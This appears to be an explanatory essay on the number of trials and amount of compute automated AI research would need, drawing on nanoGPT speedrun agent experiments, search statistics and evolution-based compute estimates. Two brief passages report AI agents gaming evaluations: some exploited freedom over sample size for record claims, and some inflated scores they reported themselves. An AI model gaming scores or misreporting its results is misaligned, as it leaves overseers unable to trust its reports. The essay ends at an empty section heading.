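# How many trials and how much compute automated AI research would need

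## What a trial is and how its cost is counted

Automated AI research uses AI systems to improve AI. The software proposes a change to a model or to how the model learns, tests the change, and keeps it if the result is better. Most changes fail, whether people or AI systems propose them, so the speed of this research depends partly on how many changes a laboratory has the computing power to test. Automated researchers could advance very quickly if a worthwhile improvement took ten tests, but if it took a million, a shortage of chips could hold them back no matter how capable they were.

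*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines the automation of AI research and development as any use of AI that accelerates it. Automation in this sense ranges from a coding assistant that saves a researcher an hour to AI systems that drive the whole process. The workshop's participants disagreed about how far along this range the field would get, and they listed access to computing power among the possible bottlenecks.

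### The research loop

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers to describe their work. Their accounts fit a loop in which someone proposes a change, writes the code for it, runs the code, scores the result, and keeps or discards the change. The researchers said that ideas come quickly compared with the coding and debugging needed to test them. Toner and colleagues found that AI has so far been most useful for coding. Once an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself) can write the code in minutes, running it is likely to become the slow and expensive part.

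Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, has automated the whole loop for one narrow problem, the nanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In the contest's optimizer track, entrants leave the model and the data alone and change only the optimizer, which is the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments of its parameters, plus a few related settings. Whoever reaches a validation loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps holds the record. (Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training; a step is one adjustment of the parameters.)

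Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts at this track by 18 AI models. Each agent had a training script, a rulebook, and a machine with eight chips and no internet access. It spent up to eight days editing the script, training the small model, checking the loss and choosing what to try next.

The last step of the loop is less reliable than it looks. When an agent reports that a new method failed, the method may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake, as one of Owen's interviewees pointed out. Prime Intellect saw the model Grok 4.5 twice reject a technique called row normalization because of bugs in its own code.

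### One optimizer study, several counts

A trial is one candidate (a design, a program, an experiment, a training run) built and scored, whether it succeeds or fails. The number of trials in a piece of research depends a good deal on what counts as a candidate. *SignMuon* (2026), a paper on optimizers, includes an experiment on a language model of about 30 million parameters. It compares four optimizers, each at four learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each step), on three sets of text, with three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the model's starting parameters.

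| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Ideas (optimizers) | 4 |
| Recipes (an optimizer at a given learning rate) | 16 |
| Recipes, counted separately for each set of text | 48 |
| Training runs, repeats with new seeds included | 144 |
| Training steps, supposing 1,000 in each run | 144,000 |

Sixteen best fits the definition, because a researcher would keep or discard a whole recipe, and the nine runs behind each recipe are nine measurements of one score. Steps are not trials, because the optimizer calculates each adjustment from the model's errors and nobody scores the adjustment to decide whether to keep it. Published figures are usually numbers of runs, because logs record runs. Since one candidate can take several runs, the number of runs is an upper limit on the number of distinct candidates.

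Researchers repeat runs because a single run gives a noisy result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project whose members had been comparing recipes on one run each, assuming without checking that the same recipe would score the same twice. When they varied only the seed, the spread between runs was roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error. Noise is an even bigger problem on the speedrun's main track. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, a contestant's account of a record attempt, djdumpling (2026) reports ten runs of the existing record code. Their average loss was 0.0006 below the 3.28 target, with a spread of about 0.0015, so roughly one run in three would have missed the target by chance.

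Ten runs of that code take about 13 minutes on one eight-chip machine. Repeating runs this way is impractical for larger models. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) tests optimizers on a model of 772 million parameters, where one run can take 120,000 steps, and repeating every configuration was judged to take too much compute. The paper repeats runs only on a model of 125 million parameters. The spread between repeats was at most 0.006, while the differences between optimizers were 0.018 or more, and the paper takes this as evidence that its comparisons are sound. This is decent evidence for the small model, but applying it to the large one assumes that noise behaves similarly there.

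### FLOP and GPU-hours

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, the unit of total computing work. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. The number of FLOPs a chip performs equals its time in use multiplied by its peak speed and by its utilization, the fraction of that peak it achieves.

The H100, a widely used chip from NVIDIA, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in the number format common in training, or about $10^{15}$. Real jobs fall well short of that, because chips wait for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts typical utilization at 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, measured an average of about 20 percent over two weeks on a collection of NVIDIA's own clusters.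 For research work, with its many small and hastily written jobs, 15 to 35 percent seems a fair range. Then

$$1 \text{ GPU-hour} = 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times (0.15 \text{ to } 0.35) \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 1.3 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}.$$

So $10^{18}$ FLOP per GPU-hour is a good round figure, within a factor of two. A more precise figure would be misleading because utilization is hard to measure. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job whose software reported 54 percent utilization while counters on the chip showed 26. The figure also holds only for chips about as fast as the H100. NVIDIA's older V100 peaks at an eighth of the H100's rate, so GPU-hours from different years must be converted before they are added.

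When the chip time is unknown, one can count the operations directly. For language models, Epoch AI's rule is six operations per parameter per token of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training a model the size of the speedrun's on a billion tokens takes about $6 \times 1.24 \times 10^{8} \times 10^{9} \approx 7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, a little less than one GPU-hour.

### Search cost

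The cost of a search is the number of trials times the compute for each, plus the compute spent on proposing the candidates:

$$\text{search cost} = N \times c + P.$$

A thousand trials at 2 GPU-hours each use 2,000 GPU-hours. The agent also uses compute to propose each trial. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if the agent reads and writes a million tokens per proposal with a model that applies 100 billion parameters to every token, each proposal takes $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. That is a fifth of a GPU-hour, or 200 GPU-hours for a thousand proposals. The whole search uses 2,200 GPU-hours, about $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

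Three kinds of compute are easy to confuse. Training compute is used to train a particular model, and Epoch AI's figures for it include the compute used to train any earlier model the developers built on. Experiment compute is what a laboratory uses for trials. A speedrun entry trains a model, but its compute counts as experiment compute because people keep the recipe and discard the model. Inference compute is used to run a finished model. When the proposers are AI agents, the term $P$ consists of inference compute. Owen's interviewees saw the compute that agents would need, particularly agents running their own experiments, as a possible obstacle.

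Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the company's earlier experiment, gives figures for both terms. Over two weeks, two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, made about 10,000 runs on the optimizer track and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. That is 1.4 GPU-hours per run and roughly $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in total. Epoch AI estimates that a single 2020 image model, the iGPT-L version of OpenAI's ImageGPT, took $8.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The agents also processed 23.9 billion tokens. At 100 billion parameters per token, this would add roughly $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about a third of the experiment compute. That estimate could be too high or too low, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the size of its model, and the token count includes cached tokens, which take much less compute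 because the system reuses earlier work on them.

### Hit rate and proxies

The hit rate is the share of trials that yield an improvement worth keeping. If ten of the thousand trials above succeed, the hit rate is 1 percent and each improvement takes 220 GPU-hours on average.

A proxy is a trial that uses less compute, such as a smaller model or a shorter run, and that researchers use to predict the result of a full one. Suppose the agent screens all thousand candidates with a proxy that takes a tenth of the compute of a full run, then gives full runs only to the best fifty. Screening takes 200 GPU-hours, the full runs take 100, and the proposals take 200 as before. The number of trials rises to 1,050, but total compute falls by more than three quarters, to 500 GPU-hours. Even if the screen wrongly drops half of the good candidates, an improvement now takes 100 GPU-hours. Proposing candidates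 rises from 9 percent of total compute to 40 percent, so the agents' own inference matters more as trials use less compute.

All this depends on how well the proxy predicts the full-scale result. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished its planned decline, and the loss at that point is a poor predictor of the final loss. One researcher told Owen about training methods that had never worked on small models but worked on large ones. Screening on small models would discard such methods. The whole speedrun is also a proxy for training at larger scale. Its best-known product, the Muon optimizer, carried over to large commercial models such as Kimi K2, but Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from such contests scale.

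### Undirected and directed search

An undirected search generates candidates without predicting which will work. Natural selection is the standard example, since mutations occur whether or not they help the organism, and random sampling of settings is another. A directed search uses knowledge, theory or a trained model to choose candidates. Most real searches fall somewhere in between. The *SignMuon* experiment is directed in its choice of four optimizers and a range of learning rates, but undirected within that grid, where it runs every combination.

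Skill at choosing experiments and reading their results, which researchers call research taste, raises the share of trials that succeed. After 24 hours on the speedrun, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had cut the baseline of 3,290 steps to 3,010, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 3,234. The ranking barely changed when Prime Intellect gave the models equal numbers of experiments instead of equal hours, so the leaders were not ahead just because they ran more. Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, but the better ones re-tested borderline results on three seeds before giving up on them, and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. The measurements are noisy because Prime Intellect took the best of several attempts for most models, but the gap between the top and bottom models is wide.

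A random search can run all its trials at once, but a directed search has to wait for results before it can use them, which adds time. Toner and colleagues discuss this constraint as serial experimentation.

### How published counts mislead

Published counts often leave out failures. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, went through the history of the speedrun's main track and found 77 records by 36 contributors, who together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Nobody knows how many attempts those records took, because the list includes only the ones that worked. Prime Intellect's logs show 10,000 runs producing seven main recipes that passed the statistical test, or about one per 1,400 runs, which suggests how many attempts such a list may omit.

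Trial counts also omit the earlier work that a system builds on. *Aster* (2026) presents an AI system that lowered the main-track record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 in eight iterations, but the system started from code that already included the improvements from 68 earlier records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) reports that Muon alone had cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and Aster's count includes none of the trials that went into inventing Muon. Prime Intellect tested the value of earlier work by requiring its agents, in one phase, to pursue only ideas that passed a novelty check, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline. Cutting off internet access does not remove this knowledge either, since language models are trained on much of the field's literature.

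Finally, people narrow a search before it begins. Keller Jordan, who created the optimizer track, fixed the model, the data and the target before any agent started, and he picked a problem that can be scored in minutes with little room for dispute. Prime Intellect's staff then stepped in about 100 times during the two-week experiment. Claude Code found one of its most useful ingredients, a variant called Contra-Muon, only because they had restarted it and it looked again at what human contestants had posted. For the later 153 attempts, Prime Intellect required eight runs with fixed seeds for every record claim, because earlier agents had exploited the freedom to choose their own sample size.

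## How many trials a search needs

The simplest search draws candidates at random from a large pool. A share $p$ of the pool would succeed, the searcher cannot tell which, and each trial reveals without error whether the candidate is a success. One trial fails with probability $1-p$. If the draws are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance $c$ of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. Solving for $n$ gives

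$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With a hit rate of 5 percent, a searcher needs 59 trials to be 95 percent sure of at least one success, since $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.95 = 58.4$. For a 50 percent chance, 14 trials are enough. When the hit rate $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so 95 percent confidence takes about $3/p$ trials.

| Hit rate | Trials for a 50% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
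|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 693,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

Raising the chance of at least one hit from 95 to 99 percent takes about 50 percent more trials, whereas a tenfold drop in the hit rate multiplies the trials needed by ten. Prime Intellect's agents produced one statistically sound recipe per 1,400 runs on the nanoGPT speedrun. At that rate, a 95 percent chance of finding another would take about 4,200 runs, or 5,900 GPU-hours. This estimate is rough because the agents built on their earlier results, so their runs were not independent.

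By the same formula, a hit rate of 5 percent or more would produce 59 failures in a row less than one time in twenty. A researcher who has seen 59 failures can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 5 percent, but cannot tell whether it is 2 percent or zero.

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) applies this reasoning to hyper-parameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate. In a simulation, it hides a target that fills 1 percent of a space of possible settings. Random search finds the target within $T$ trials with probability $1-0.99^T$, which is 99.4 percent at 512 trials, the largest experiment. The formula does not depend on the number of settings, so a target that fills 1 percent of the space is equally easy to hit with three settings or five. The number of trials in a grid search, which tries every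 combination of a few values for each setting, grows exponentially with the number of settings.

They also trained small neural networks on eight image-classification data sets and compared the results with an earlier study's grid searches, which had averaged 100 trials per data set. Eight trials with randomly chosen settings matched or beat the grids, because only one to four of the seven settings mattered on any one data set and a grid uses most of its trials to vary the others. For example, if only one of two settings matters, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of it, while nine random trials test nine.

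This result depended a lot on how common good settings were. Eight random trials have a 95 percent chance of hitting a region only if it fills at least 31 percent of the space. When Bergstra and Bengio added ways of preprocessing the data, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more, it found better networks than searches of the smaller space had found. Random search has since become the baseline for automated searches over network designs, where good candidates can be much rarer.

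### The best of n draws

The formula above assumes a fixed bar for success. A laboratory usually keeps a change only if it beats the best recipe so far, so each success raises the bar. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that after $K$ independent draws the chance that the next one beats them all is about $1/K$, whatever distribution the draws come from, because each draw is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of record-breaking draws is therefore the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which is 5.2 for the first hundred draws, 9.8 for the first 10,000 and 14.4 for the first million. An undirected search that has made $K$ trials needs another $K$ for an even chance of any improvement, and another $19K$ for a 95 percent chance.

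How big those records are depends on how the quality of ideas varies. If quality follows a bell curve (the normal distribution), very good ideas are extremely rare. The expected best of $n$ draws, in standard deviations above the average, is

$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi$ the share of draws below $x$. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general form of this integral, which has no exact solution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a formula that works for any $n$ from 2 to 100 million:

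$$E_n \approx (0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4.$$

An older formula from *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples* (Chen and Tyler, 1999) agrees with it to within 1 percent at the sizes used here.

If the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution, the best of $n$ ideas is on average $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ times as good as the average idea. A power law, or Pareto distribution, has a much fatter tail. The chance that an idea's quality exceeds $x$ is $x^{-\beta}$, and the quality of the best of $n$ ideas grows in proportion to $n^{1/\beta}$, so very large successes are more common when $\beta$ is small.

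| Distribution of quality | Unit | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | standard deviations above average | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Exponential | multiples of the average | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Power law, $\beta = 2$ | multiples of the smallest value | 18 | 177 | 1,772 |

The units differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only along each row. Suppose a laboratory goes from a thousand trials to a million. If quality follows a bell curve and one standard deviation is worth a 1 percent saving in training compute, the best idea improves from a 3.2 percent saving to 4.9 percent, which hardly justifies a thousand times as many chips. If quality is exponential and the average idea saves 1 percent, the best idea improves from 7.5 percent to 14.4 percent. Under a power law with $\beta = 2$, the best idea becomes 32 times as good. A fat tail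 does not guarantee a large gain, since with $\beta = 10$ the best idea becomes only twice as good.

Nobody has settled which shape describes ideas in AI research. The 77 records on the speedrun's main track removed an average of about 4 percent of the training time each, while the Muon optimizer alone removed 21 percent. That looks more uneven than a bell curve, but it is weak evidence because the list includes only successes, and they build on one another.

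### Search models of economic growth

Some economists' models of technological progress use the same arithmetic. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) sought to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of people working in research rose sixfold. In his model, researchers draw production techniques from a probability distribution, and producers use the best one found for each good. Breakthroughs get harder to find as technology advances because each new technique has to beat a better existing one.

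Jones restates that this model produces steady growth only if the number of draws grows exponentially, for instance because the number of researchers does, and the distribution has a power-law tail. If draws grow at a rate $g$ each year, the best technique improves at $g/\beta$. With $\beta = 3$, 6 percent more draws every year produces 2 percent growth. If the tail is exponential, the same growth in draws adds only a constant amount to the best technique each year, so the growth rate falls towards zero.

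*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties. The number of possible combinations grows so fast that it soon stops limiting growth, which then depends on how many of them people can process into usable form.

Jones combines the two models. If a recipe can include or leave out each of $N$ ingredients, there are $2^N$ possible recipes: about a million for 20 ingredients and a trillion for 40. The best draw from an exponential distribution grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, and the logarithm of $2^N$ is proportional to $N$. So if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the quality of the best recipe does too, even without a power law. With a bell curve, it still grows exponentially, but at half the rate.

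Kortum's model implies a constant number of valuable new ideas each year, each a large step, while Jones's implies a growing number of small ones. Jones finds that annual patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favors his model. I would not rely heavily on this evidence for AI research, since patent counts also respond to changes in the law and in company habits.

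A laboratory short of chips has a more basic reason for caution, which is that Jones's model assumes researchers who add an ingredient learn the quality of every recipe that contains it. Adding a 41st ingredient creates another trillion recipes, more than any laboratory could try. Weitzman's model, in which researchers are limited by how many candidates they can process, fits such a laboratory better. The laboratory could still benefit from the trillion recipes if it could learn about them without trying each one.

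### Partial credit

A lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has $10^{10}$ possible settings. A thief who learns only whether the lock has opened will need about five billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and will need at most 100 tries.

At the speedrun's 1.4 GPU-hours per run, a hundred trials take 140 GPU-hours, and ten billion would keep 1.6 million GPUs busy for a year. Other searches fall between these two. If the ten-dial lock clicks only when two neighboring dials are both right, the thief has five pairs to solve with 100 settings each, which takes at most 500 tries. If it clicks only when a group of five dials is right, the maximum is 200,000. The compute a search needs depends mostly on how many things have to be right at once before the score improves.

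The example comes from Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), in which each dial has a hundred settings, so a thief would need fifty billion billion tries on average without clicks and 500 with them. Simon also told a parable about two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts. One has to start the whole watch again whenever the telephone interrupts him. The other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. Simon estimated that if there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption at each part, the first watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long. He used the parable to argue that complex organisms can evolve in a reasonable time if there are stable intermediate forms. He warned that the safe example may exaggerate the savings and that the watchmaker parable probably understates them.

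In language model research, validation loss falls by small amounts as a recipe improves, so a researcher can keep a change that helps slightly and build on it. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best idea from a million trials in a single batch should be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. A thousand rounds of a thousand trials, with each round starting from the previous round's winner, would gain about 3.2 standard deviations per round and 3,200 in total. That total assumes that the gains add up and that good ideas never become scarcer, which cannot stay true for long. The rounds also have to run one after another. But even a few dozen such rounds would easily beat the single batch.

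Settings in real research also interact. A new optimizer may look worse than the old one until someone changes the learning rate as well, so the search has to tune both together. This is probably one reason the better agents on the speedrun retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed.

*FML-bench* (2026) gives some evidence on how the frequency of improvements affects a search. It compares six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. A simple greedy agent, which always builds on its best result so far, nearly matched the best of the six, which keeps several lines of work open and branches between them. Greedy search tended to do better where improvements were plentiful, and branching or evolutionary search where they were sparse. The paper also introduces a seventh agent that explores more broadly when its progress stalls, and it outperformed the other six. This is an early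 result from 18 tasks, but one would expect broader exploration to help more when improvements are sparse.

### Picking winners from noisy scores

Real scores depend partly on luck, which we have ignored so far, so a search that keeps the best score partly selects for luck. Suppose someone ran the speedrun's record code 100 times without changing anything. With the spread of 0.0015 that djdumpling measured between runs, the best run would score about 0.0038 better than the average one, even though the code had not improved. That difference is six times the margin by which the code beats its target on average.

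When candidates do differ, some of the winner's lead is real. Suppose quality and noise both follow bell curves, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. The expected lead of the best score among $n$ candidates is then $E_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$, and the fraction of that lead that reflects true quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

If noise and quality have equal variance, half the apparent gain will disappear when someone repeats the experiment. Averaging $k$ runs of each candidate divides $\sigma_e^2$ by $k$, so 80 percent of the apparent gain would be real with four runs and 90 percent with nine. The extra runs use compute that could have tested other candidates. The next table shows this trade-off for a budget of 10,000 runs and equal variances, with gains in standard deviations of quality.

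| Runs per candidate | Candidates tested | Apparent gain of the winner | True gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Testing every candidate once gives the highest measured gain but only a middling true gain. Five runs each is near the optimum if every candidate gets the same number, but an uneven split does better. If the laboratory runs 9,000 candidates once and then runs the best 100 ten more times each, the true gain is roughly 3.6 for the same budget. The strongest agents on the speedrun did something similar when they re-tested borderline results.

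The best number of repeats also depends on the tail of the distribution of idea quality. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues studied this in 2020 for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. According to *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), they showed that when this tail is fat, a firm should test many ideas on small samples instead of a few on large ones. A huge success stands out even in a noisy test, so noisy tests do less harm than leaving such an idea untested. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) makes a similar recommendation for Netflix, where the optimal number of tests was typically much larger than the number the company ran. It cautions that the average idea may get worse as a firm tests ten times as many.

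Agents usually score every candidate on the same validation set, a fixed sample of data held back from training, which can cause an error that more runs do not correct. After enough rounds, an agent may have found changes that improve scores on that sample but not on other data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) defines this error as the gap between the reported score of an agent's best model and that model's true score on new data. The gap could in principle be large, but it tends to stay small in ordinary machine-learning research, and the paper investigates why.

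This problem has been measured in AI agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark where agents enter machine-learning competitions and can win medals. The medal rate was 9 to 13 percentage points higher when the experimenters chose each agent's final entry by its score on hidden test data, which real competitors can't see, than when they chose it by validation score. Reuse of the validation set explains part of this gap. Agents also gamed scores that they reported themselves, and bugs sometimes inflated the results.

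In 2012, Bergstra and Bengio partly corrected for luck in choosing the best trial. When several trials had nearly equal validation scores, they reported a weighted average of all the trials' test scores instead of the test score of the top-ranked trial. Each trial's weight was the probability that it was really the best. The averages were lower than the usual method's figures because they depended less on a single lucky trial.

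### What direction does to the count

A search needs about $3/p$ trials, where $p$ is the hit rate, so a proposer with ten times the hit rate needs about a tenth as many trials. Simon attributed this kind of selectivity to feedback from paths already tried and to experience with similar problems.

Better proposals can justify using much more inference compute. In the previous section's example, each trial took 2 GPU-hours to run and 0.2 to propose. At a hit rate of 0.1 percent, finding a success takes about 6,600 GPU-hours in total. If a slower, more careful agent raised the hit rate to 1 percent, it could use 20 GPU-hours per proposal, a hundred times as many, and the total would be about the same. If it used fewer than 20, the search would take less compute overall.

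Good judgment about which ideas to try can matter even more when the aim is to find the best possible idea. If idea quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 random ideas is on average 1.35 standard deviations better than the best of 100. A proposer whose average idea is 1.35 standard deviations better therefore gets as much from 100 trials as a random proposer gets from 10,000. If the distribution has a fat tail instead, extra trials help more and can make up for weaker judgment. How much research taste varies among people or AI systems has to be measured.

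Hit rates also change during a search. A good proposer tries its most promising ideas first, so the hit rate over the first fifty trials will probably be higher than over the next five thousand.

Mathematics also limits how general a proposer's advantage can be. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, if only distinct trials are counted. For example, suppose there are three candidates, each either good or bad, which gives eight possible problems. Whichever candidate a searcher tests first is good in four of the eight. Two tests find a good candidate in six of them, and three tests in seven. No order of testing does better, even if the searcher picks each candidate after seeing the earlier results, because across all eight problems one candidate's score carries no information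 about another's.

A method that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse on others. A thief who listens for clicks quickly opens locks that click at the right digits, but some possible locks click at the wrong digits, and on those the thief would do better to ignore the sound.

*No Free Lunch*, a commentary by Strauss and Balasubramanian, notes that people often misunderstand the no-free-lunch theorem. Directed search can still be useful under the theorem, because nobody faces every possible problem with equal probability. Wolpert and Macready show that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on, and real problems have a lot of structure. For example, similar recipes usually get similar losses. A proposer could therefore outperform its rivals on every problem a laboratory cares about without contradicting the theorem.

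The theorem does imply that a proposer's hit rate depends on the problem. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 on the speedrun's optimizer track, but whether it would also be better at choosing training data, for example, depends on how much the two problems have in common.

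## The trials and compute evolution used

Natural selection is the only undirected search known to have produced general intelligence. Several people have estimated how much compute this search took by adding up the operations in the nervous systems of every animal that ever lived. The best-known estimate is about $10^{41}$ FLOP. Some researchers also treat this estimate as an upper limit on the compute people would need to build human-level AI, since engineers ought to do at least as well as random mutation.

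### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, ask how fast a computer would have to be to repeat evolution in one year. Testing a candidate for intelligence would plausibly mean simulating how its brain develops, learns and thinks, so they count neurons. There are about $10^{19}$ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, $10^5$, there would be $10^{24}$ insect neurons, though most small insects have far fewer. They multiply by ten to allow for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles and mammals, which gives $10^{25}$. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than $10^7$ people with under $10^{11}$ neurons each.

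Estimates of the computing speed needed to simulate one neuron in real time differ by ten orders of magnitude, depending on how much detail the simulation includes. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year also requires running the simulation a billion times faster than real time. Simulating $10^{25}$ neurons at that rate therefore takes $10^{25} \times 10^{9}$ times the speed needed for one neuron in real time.

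| How the simulation treats a neuron | FLOP per second for one neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOP per second) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 at the lowest | $10^{34}$ | $3 \times 10^{41}$ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | $10^{37}$ | $3 \times 10^{44}$ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | $10^{40}$ | $4 \times 10^{47}$ |
| Neuron split into many compartments | 12 billion at the highest | $10^{44}$ | $4 \times 10^{51}$ |

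Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$. The upper end matches the table, but their own inputs give $10^{34}$ at the lower end. They would get $10^{31}$ if they had accidentally applied the saving from abstract models twice. Because these are speeds, they have to be multiplied by the 32 million seconds in a year before they can be compared with a total such as $10^{41}$.

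The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. Another century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude and reach $10^{31}$ FLOP per second, a thousandth of the smallest requirement in the table.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when people would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, bases six estimates of the required compute on facts about biology. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the compute needed to build such an AI by repeating the search that evolution performed:

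$$10^{16} \text{ seconds} \times 10^{21} \text{ animals} \times 10^{4} \text{ FLOP per second for each} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}.$$

She counts time from when animals split from their nearest relatives, roughly 600 million years ago, which she takes as the date of the first neurons. That is $1.9 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, so the unrounded product is $1.9 \times 10^{41}$. The population is the number of nematodes, which are tiny worms, alive at any time, between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$. For the last factor, she assumes about one operation per second for each connection in a nematode's nervous system. The laboratory worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 connections.

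It is reasonable to treat every ancestor as a worm because there were very few humans for nearly all of this history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed similar. This holds even though seven billion people at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each perform $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP per second in total, close to the $10^{25}$ of all nematodes.

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's population comes to about $3 \times 10^{23}$ neurons at 33 FLOP per second each. That is fewer neurons than Shulman and Bostrom count, and each needs nearly as little compute as in their most abstract model, so her total falls at the bottom of their range. Her figure would be tens of thousands of times higher if a useful simulation needed electrically realistic neurons.

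Cotra gave the evolution anchor a long tail toward lower values, with a spread of about five orders of magnitude, and said it was the hypothesis she had spent the least time on. She believed people could improve on evolution fairly easily, but left the center at $10^{41}$, partly to make up for things she had omitted, such as the precursors of neurons and the compute needed to simulate DNA in very simple animals.

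### Counting organisms

In evolution, each organism is a trial, its genome is the candidate, and its number of offspring is the score. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have ever lived.

Most of those creatures were microbes. There are 4 to $6 \times 10^{30}$ bacteria and similar single-celled organisms alive today, and since they have no neurons, they add nothing to the $10^{41}$ FLOP. Most also carry an exact copy of their parent's genome, so they repeat an old candidate. AI engineers can leave out much of what microbes achieved. For example, they don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, because computers run on electricity.

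If each worm lived for a year, Cotra's factors imply $6 \times 10^{29}$ animal lives over 600 million years, at $3 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP each. (Many worms live for only a few weeks, which would mean more trials with less compute each.) An H100 does $3 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP in about a millisecond. Mutation uses no compute to propose candidates, so multiplying the number of lives by the compute per life gives the total for the search, which is again about $1.9 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP.

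Human lives were much rarer than animal lives, and each took far more compute. A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for 32 years performs $10^{24}$ FLOP, or a million GPU-hours. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. If ten million of them were alive at any time, which is probably too many, they lived about $2 \times 10^{12}$ lives and their brains performed about $2 \times 10^{36}$ FLOP. Those lives amount to $3 \times 10^{-18}$ of the animal trials but $10^{-5}$ of the compute. These shares differ so much that the number of trials evolution needed is a poor guide to the compute it needed, and vice versa.

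### How much one offspring reveals

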